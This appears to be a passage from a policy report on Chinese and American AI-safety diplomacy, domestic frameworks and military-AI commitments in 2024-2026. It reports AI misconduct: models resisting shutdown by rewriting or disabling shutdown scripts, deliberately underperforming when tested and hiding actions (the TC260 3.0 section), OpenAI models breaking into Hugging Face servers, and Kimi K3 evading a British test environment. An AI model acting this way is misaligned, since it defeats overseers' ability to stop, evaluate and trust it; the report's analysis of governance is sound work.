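Ten days later Xi was in Washington, where he told Trump on 24 September that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good", and to always keep its development under human control. He had said much the same in Shanghai to an audience largely from developing countries, but now he was speaking to the leader of the only country with stronger AI than China's, and he described the responsibility as one the two countries shared.

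The White House announced the results the next day. The two governments would open a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and hold a follow-up exchange in November. Axios reported that Washington had also announced a channel for AI incidents. If it worked, such a channel could be useful after a case like the break-in at Hugging Face, when the affected government would want to know quickly whether the cause was a foreign intelligence service or a test that had gone wrong.

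A channel for talking about accidents does not limit what anyone may build, and the two governments did not announce thresholds, inspections or a list of forbidden systems. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides wanted to avoid a catastrophe but had also proclaimed the value of AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Trump had told reporters earlier in the month that "whoever wins with AI wins".

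According to the White House, the two sides also agreed to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", the label that Trump prefers. The label could be misread, because an American official who mentions super intelligence may now be talking about a chatbot. Two months later, China's official English account of the next meeting still used "artificial intelligence", which raises some doubt about how firmly the two sides had agreed on this or anything else.

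### The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026

On 16 November, three days before that meeting, *Qiushi* published an essay signed Qing Yuan (青原) on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. The first of its three parts described dangers that cross borders: faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems in several cities during 2026, and autonomous weapons that could escalate a conflict by mistake. The sentence that followed drew attention abroad.

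Qing Yuan wrote that, "more alarming still", frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发, *zhineng baofa*), AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect. There might even be "major safety risks that threaten human survival".

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI systems, each generation faster than the last, until they are far beyond human understanding. Some Chinese readers take *baofa* more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of reactions to the essay. The usual Chinese term for the hypothesis is *zhineng baozha*. But Qing Yuan had written in the previous paragraph that advanced agents were showing signs of continuous self-evolution, which favours reading *baofa* as an intelligence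 explosion. The ambiguity also matters little for the rest of the sentence, which moves from unintended goals to a threat to human survival in the same order as Western researchers' argument.

This is a warning of existential risk, and it goes beyond anything China had accepted at Bletchley Park. It also partly resolves Arcesati's doubt about whether Chinese officials had alignment in mind. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Less authoritative Chinese texts had used similar words before. According to AsiaOne, an expert commentary on the internet regulator's website, published after the regulator revised its framework in September 2025, mentioned loss-of-control risks that threaten "human survival and development".

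The essay's authority is less certain. The editors of a Central Committee journal would not print a claim about human survival that they expected the leadership to reject. But the journal gives no office or employer for Qing Yuan, which may well be a pen name, whereas Chen Yixin's essay carried his title. Jacquesthibs notes that some people read the sentence on survival as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Qing Yuan quoted Xi at length in the third part of the essay but did not attribute that sentence to him or anyone else.

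The editors stood by the warning. On 27 November, after it had attracted foreign attention, the website republished the essay's section on dangers as a separate article, with the warning unchanged. The two people credited with planning the article had also edited the July commentary on the OpenAI incident, so the same small group at one journal may have been behind all three texts.

Qing Yuan's proposed remedies are much milder than the danger. Qing Yuan wanted governments to draw "safety red lines that cannot be crossed", a phrase that the scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety would recognise, but did not say where the lines should be, who would enforce them or what would happen to a developer who crossed one. In the same sentence, Qing Yuan asked for industry to have reasonable room to experiment and for AI's full economic value to be released. In the sentence before it,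 Qing Yuan defended each country's right to choose how it governs AI and rejected any single regulatory template.

Qing Yuan also complained that existing international rules are poorly enforced and that countries discuss matters endlessly without deciding them. The essay proposes more dialogue, compatible standards and a gradual move towards a shared code of conduct, rather than a treaty.

Because the great powers distrust each other, Qing Yuan advised countries to build trust by starting with easy subjects: climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and services that improve daily life. *Qiushi* also reprinted this advice on 27 November. The approach makes diplomatic sense, since governments that can't agree on disaster relief are unlikely to agree on superintelligence. But if frontier models are already slipping out of human control, countries would be leaving the most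 urgent danger in the essay until near the end.

The table compares the essay with the other main Chinese statements of the period.

| Statement | Standing | Strongest warning | Request that comes closest to a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding in Davos, January 2025 | Vice-premier, answering a question | Disorderly competition; a "Pandora's box" | "Strong and effective rules" made through the UN |
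| Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | President's keynote, published in full | "Loss of control" | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Chen's essay, September 2026 | Minister, in a regulator's journal | Threats to political security | A domestic system of risk control |
| Guo's answer, 15 September 2026 | Foreign ministry spokesman | AI "getting out of control" | Prompt safeguards; a UN-led framework |
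| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | Party theory journal; author's office unknown | A threat to human survival | Undefined red lines |

By late 2026, a Party organ had mentioned existential risk and the president had mentioned loss of control. No Chinese leader had publicly combined the two, and the foreign ministry had not included human survival in any proposal to other governments. The statement with the most frightening language has the least certain authority. Ding called most clearly for rules, but he was worried about competition.

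### Two accounts of the Shenzhen talks

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. Xi said the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control. The sentence comes after mentions of drugs, illegal immigration and online fraud, and before Taiwan.

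Xinhua attributes this to Xi and does not report that Trump agreed. The only agreement it reports is that the two sides would map out an action plan for their relationship in general. It does not mention guardrails, military AI or the dialogue that the White House had announced in September.

The Americans described a more productive meeting. On 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the same day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent ranked this among the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve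 humans* (2026).

If Bessent's account is right, the two leaders went further than their governments had in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi said that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. "Any military decisions" seems to include the use of air defence systems that have to fire within seconds, and neither army is likely to have accepted a ban on those. "Involved" may mean only that a human approved the system in advance. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

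The two accounts don't contradict each other. Chinese summaries of such meetings are short and omit a lot. Xi may have agreed to guardrails in conversation without wanting to publish a commitment that nobody had yet defined. Or Trump and Bessent may have described a general remark about human control as an agreement. China had little reason to hide a deal on military AI, since its diplomats had said for years that people must stay in control of weapons, and publishing one would have caused it no trouble at home. It is therefore somewhat more likely that the Americans exaggerated than that China hid an agreement, but the evidence for either is weak.

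Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that despite their warm words, the leaders did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls. Xi had raised this quarrel in his paragraph on safety in July. Joint guardrails on the strongest models would be difficult to design without deciding who may buy the chips used to train them.

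### Binding limits and a slower race

The American government was no closer to binding limits in these months. On 29 September, four days after Xi left Washington, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. The law firm Arnold & Porter described it in November as a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

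The accord is more specific than anything China asked of other countries in 2026. It includes dates, named companies and auditors, while the Chinese statements mention monitoring and early warning only in general terms. But the accord applies to American industry and has no international provisions, and a company that violated it would not be breaking the law. Neither government asked the other for a treaty on frontier AI.

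Calls to slow down came mostly from people outside both governments. Amodei said he was slowing his own company's work, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that progress in AI "should be slower". Trump played down the need to slow down. On the Chinese side, Guo said in September that AI was developing "at an incredible speed", but he wanted better safeguards rather than slower development.

Chinese media did publish a foreigner's case for slowing the AI race. In October, the French policy expert Nicolas Miailhe attended a forum on global governance in Xiong'an, near Beijing, and gave an interview to the Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper). In the interview, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), he argued that nobody would tolerate a 20 per cent risk of disaster from aircraft or medicines. He wanted China and the United States to draw common red lines on loss of control and malicious use, beginning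 with shared arrangements for detecting and responding to incidents. He said a real slowdown would require the two countries to agree on what must not be done and ensure that everyone complied, because if one side refused limits, the others would have little reason to slow down alone.

Miailhe's reasoning explains why Beijing might not offer to slow down first, but not why no Chinese official proposed that both countries slow down together, especially in September, when the heads of two leading American companies had just said they wanted a slower pace. One likely reason is suspicion of the executives' motives, since Amodei had tied his proposal to keeping China behind. Another is that Chinese companies are pursuing AI that improves itself, the capability that alarmed Qing Yuan. Zhipu, one of the country's leading developers, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs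 reports, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea".

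## Whether China's domestic rules and military commitments match its diplomacy

Chinese regulators could order Zhipu and Tencent to test their models for loss of control, or forbid them to build self-improving AI, without a treaty or Washington's agreement. The rules China sets for its own developers and the limits it accepts on its armed forces are therefore better evidence of how seriously it takes its warnings than its speeches are. The fairest comparison is with the United States and Britain, which also warn about dangers they have done little to regulate.

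### The Third Plenum and the safety frameworks

The Party made its most authoritative commitment on AI safety in July 2024 at the Third Plenum, a Central Committee meeting that set economic and social policy for the next five years. Its decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". According to Singer and colleagues, the committee listed this goal among public safety issues such as pandemics and cybersecurity, but did not state which AI risks it meant. The official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A senior official from Jiangsu province went further in a signed *People's Daily* article, calling for research on frontier safety and on keeping general-purpose models controllable, but the article was not a statement of the committee's view.

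Two months later, under the guidance of the internet regulator, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the first of three safety frameworks. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists loss of control last among its risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. The committee warned in one sentence that AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and attempt "to seize control from humans". Its advice on this group of risks begins with filtering training data and checking outputs, which would do little to stop a system already copying itself. The committee gave more space to foreign export controls, which it also classed as an AI safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software.

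TC260 took loss of control more seriously in version 2.0, published in September 2025. The new version described a sudden leap in AI's intelligence that could come before a bid for power, as The Straits Times reports, and added preventing loss of control to its governing principles. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a new appendix, which says people should keep the final decision at critical stages. The committee also suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These are much like the stop button Zhang Jun wanted in 2023, but TC260 was addressing Chinese developers rather than other governments.

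Two Chinese experts thought the change was important. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks "into policy considerations". Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap", according to China Daily. Both were interpreting the framework for Chinese readers, and Wang's commentary appeared on the regulator's website.

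TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of a national cybersecurity week in Jinan. Research institutes and companies helped write it, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface, TC260 warned that AI had begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and that its speed and direction might exceed what humans can foresee and control.

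The committee also promised timely action against risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展). The corresponding sentence in 2024 covered only national security, the public interest and individual rights. The committee, which works under a government regulator, thus mentioned a threat to human survival in a document for Chinese developers two months before *Qiushi* mentioned one.

One panel in version 3.0 of the framework describes models that reportedly kept running when users told them to stop, and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script. It also describes models that detected they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. TC260 classed this behaviour as an "inherent" risk, and AI that escapes human control as a "secondary" one. Xi had used the same two words in his Shanghai speech that July without defining them. The framework shows that the regulator's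 experts use those words for the kind of loss of control that Western researchers fear, though it can't prove that Xi meant the same.

TC260's proposed response to catastrophe is weak by comparison. It wanted experts to "actively study" guidelines that countries could agree on, and called promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务).

None of the three frameworks binds developers. Haynes Boone's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* describes the first as non-binding guidance, and Sheehan and Singer write the same of the second. Nothing in the official notice of the third gives it legal force. Sheehan and Singer compare the frameworks with the voluntary risk guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. By late 2025 China had already made some standards binding, but these covered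 the labelling of AI-generated content, which has little to do with AI systems that resist human control.

### An institute that cannot require anything

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) represents the country in talks with foreign AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research organisations under the industry ministry. Tsinghua is at its centre, and the network uses the university's address and telephone number. The network's best-known experts are Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng, who both signed the Ditchley statement, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, announced the network in Paris, but her name is not on its website.

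CnAISDA has no power to make a company submit a model for testing or delay a release. In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget, and its website seemed to exist only in English. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in its Chinese name.

Some CnAISDA members test models, including for dangerous chemical knowledge, though the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. CnAISDA's launch document is bolder than anything from the foreign ministry, calling for early warnings about AI that might bring "catastrophic or existential risks" and for the means to stop dangerous models from spreading. However, Fu argued at the time that open-source models had safety advantages over Western companies' closed models, a position that suits Chinese developers.

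Britain's institute had more than 100 full-time staff and about £50 million a year. The Chinese model Kimi K3 evaded a British test environment. But the British and American institutes have also depended on companies for access to unreleased models, and neither could forbid a release. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety".

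Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the planned World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety. Neither body has the power to inspect or test models, so the change would not solve that problem.

### What the law demands of frontier models

China had no unified national law on AI in November 2026, according to the Chinese business magazine Caixin. Its most important binding rules for large models are the interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values", and they require companies whose services could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Singer and colleagues explain that these assessments focus mainly on politically sensitive content.

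TC260's 2024 technical requirements, which companies follow when they register, show that China regulates unacceptable answers more strictly than AI that could deceive people or copy itself. At least 90 per cent of a model's sampled answers must be acceptable, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should not answer. On deception and self-copying, the committee only told providers to be cautious and pay attention, without setting a test or a pass mark.

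The 2023 measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. The exemption makes sense for content control, since a model cannot spread forbidden ideas to the public if the public cannot use it. But a model may be most dangerous before its release, when its developers have not finished testing it and may already be using it to write code or do research. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 had not been released.

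In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers must improve their ability to discover, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions, according to The Straits Times. The agencies listed "operational loss of control" among the risks. This is the closest Chinese regulators have come to a working rule on loss of control, though a requirement to "improve" is hard to enforce without a standard for what is sufficient. Chinese standards also let developers hire outside assessors but do not put independent monitors inside companies, which Anthropic has advocated.

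China has been planning a general AI law for years. The State Council included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but left it out in 2025. In March 2026 the justice minister promised faster research into AI legislation, and on 31 July a spokesman for the economic planning agency promised to speed up work on the law itself, Sina reported.

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the agency, announced that China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" legislation, along with safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. iFeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) adds that developers and operators would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies would get transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which they can try new products under looser rules. Wang did not mention a threshold for dangerous capabilities, or a power to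 stop a company from training a model. According to Sina Finance, he also asked for global governance rules and shared safety standards, although China had not yet finished its own rules on AI safety.

The same criticism applies to Britain. In December 2026 the British leader, Andy Burnham, warned that AI could soon operate without human control and wanted an urgent international agreement (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). The government had promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

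The clearest legal duties in the United States come from a California law that took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including a model evading its developer's control, and to report serious incidents. It doesn't require them to get permission before training or releasing a model, but it is more specific about loss of control than any Chinese law.

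### A ban on weapons that nobody wants

China has talked about binding law more readily when discussing weapons. In 2016 its diplomats told parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that they supported a legally binding protocol on lethal autonomous weapons, like the existing protocol banning blinding lasers. In April 2018 they called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing or producing them. When Zhang Jun demanded in 2023 that machines must not kill autonomously, he was therefore repeating an old position.

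The difficulty is the definition. In a 2018 working paper, China's delegation gave lethal autonomous weapons five basic characteristics:

- They carry enough force to kill.
- They act without any human intervention or control throughout a task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of conditions and targets.
- They learn and expand their abilities beyond what people expect.

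If a weapon must have all five characteristics to count, the ban would cover almost nothing. A drone that chose and killed its own targets would escape it if the operator could call the drone back, or if its software stayed the same after it left the factory. A military would have little reason to order a weapon that fires indiscriminately and can't be switched off, since it might hit its own forces, and the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks. In a 2022 paper, China again used these characteristics to define "unacceptable" weapons and would allow highly autonomous ones as long as people could control and suspend them.

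China's position still included a real safeguard, an operator's ability to stop a weapon. But China could support a treaty on those terms and still build nearly every weapon it was likely to want.

The United States and Britain did not support any treaty. Both argued in these talks that existing law was sufficient, and preferred non-binding principles and national policies. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves the American military to decide what is appropriate. Britain also used a very demanding definition for years, under which a system had to understand "higher-level intent" to count as autonomous. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that this definition was out of step with those of most other governments.

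In December 2023 the General Assembly voted on its first resolution about autonomous weapons, which asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. The United States and Britain voted in favour, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. The resolution did not commit any state to a treaty, so a government that wanted one risked little by supporting it.

### The military AI conferences and nuclear weapons

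A separate series of conferences covers the responsible military use of AI. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, China endorsed a short call to action, as did the United States and Britain, that invited governments to develop national policies and continue discussions.

China sent officials to the second conference, in Seoul in September 2024, but did not endorse its "blueprint for action". About 60 countries did, including the United States and Britain. The blueprint was more detailed and included a call for human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. At the third conference, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration, Reuters reported. Britain endorsed it, but China and the United States did not.

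China therefore accepted the vaguest of the three texts and declined the two that followed. The United States has moved in the same direction, but later and under a new president. Beijing still prefers vague language. In September 2026, Sun Lei, China's deputy ambassador to the UN, urged governments to approach military AI cautiously, to avoid miscalculation and an arms race, The Straits Times reports.

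China made its most concrete commitment two months after the Seoul conference, when Xi and Joe Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible" way, a phrase from China's 2023 Initiative. The United States, Britain and France had pledged to keep human control over that decision in 2022, and an American official had publicly asked China and Russia in May 2024 to make the same pledge.

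The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the earlier Western pledge and the Seoul blueprint also cover the actions that inform that decision. The difference matters because AI could cause a nuclear war without controlling any missiles. If an AI warning system mistook a flock of birds for an attack and a president had six minutes to act, a human would still make the decision, but in response to a false alarm. Neither the Lima statement nor the Western pledge includes a means of verification.

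It is still the only one of these military commitments that China's president made jointly with the country's main rival. The understanding that American officials described after the Shenzhen talks in November 2026 would go further, but China has not confirmed it.

| | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on loss of control in frontier models | Non-binding frameworks; an AI law planned | Voluntary federal accord; a California law on disclosure | Bill promised in 2024, not introduced by the end of 2025 |
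| Safety institute | A network with no power over companies | Tests by agreement with companies | Tests by agreement with companies |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | For a ban on use, narrowly defined | Against | Against |
| The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Joint statement, 2024 | Pledge in 2022; joint statement, 2024 | Pledge in 2022 |

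### Whether the concern is real

A sceptic would argue that China can regulate AI quickly when it wants to. The internet regulator published a draft of its generative AI rules in April 2023, and the final version was in force by August. China imposes numerical tests for political content, but more than two years after its first safety framework it still has no compulsory test for whether AI systems can copy themselves. Its officials can't blame a divided legislature, as American officials can. The sceptic would add that CnAISDA was set up to deal with foreigners, and that China's proposed weapons ban would not restrict its army. Even Singer and colleagues, who think CnAISDA's experts are sincere, judge that the government backed it mainly out of "aspirations for global participation".

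China's statements about AI risk do not seem to be meant only for foreigners, since so many of them are written for Chinese readers. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the frameworks are aimed mostly at China's own ministries, standards bodies and developers. TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before the UN General Assembly, where it would have had a world audience. In it, TC260 also warned that open models help criminals, which a propagandist would have left out because Chinese diplomats praise open models and Chinese companies depend on them.

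The Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI, only the second in its history, is even stronger evidence that China's domestic policy matches its diplomacy. According to the official summary, AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges", and the leaders wanted systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xi proposed almost the same list internationally fifteen months later, so in this case foreign policy followed domestic policy. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have also signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry body that the industry ministry guides.

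Those who believe China's concern is real have to explain why it has produced so few obligations. If China's leaders thought loss of control was close, exempting unreleased models would be reckless. Fear of falling behind the United States partly explains the lack of obligations, but not why regulators have not required even a confidential report on dangerous capabilities, which would hardly slow a company down.

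The most likely explanation is that Chinese leaders take the danger seriously but rank it below economic growth and political control. Sheehan and Singer found that China puts development ahead of risk "in both rhetoric and practice", and hopes that technical standards and testing will make heavy regulation unnecessary. That would explain why there is detailed guidance but no law. If so, Beijing's priorities are less unusual than its admirers and critics suggest, since Washington has also relied on voluntary commitments.

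The planned AI law will show whether the ranking has changed. Its drafters will have to decide whether developers must disclose incidents that happen inside a laboratory, and whether the law covers models that a company never releases.
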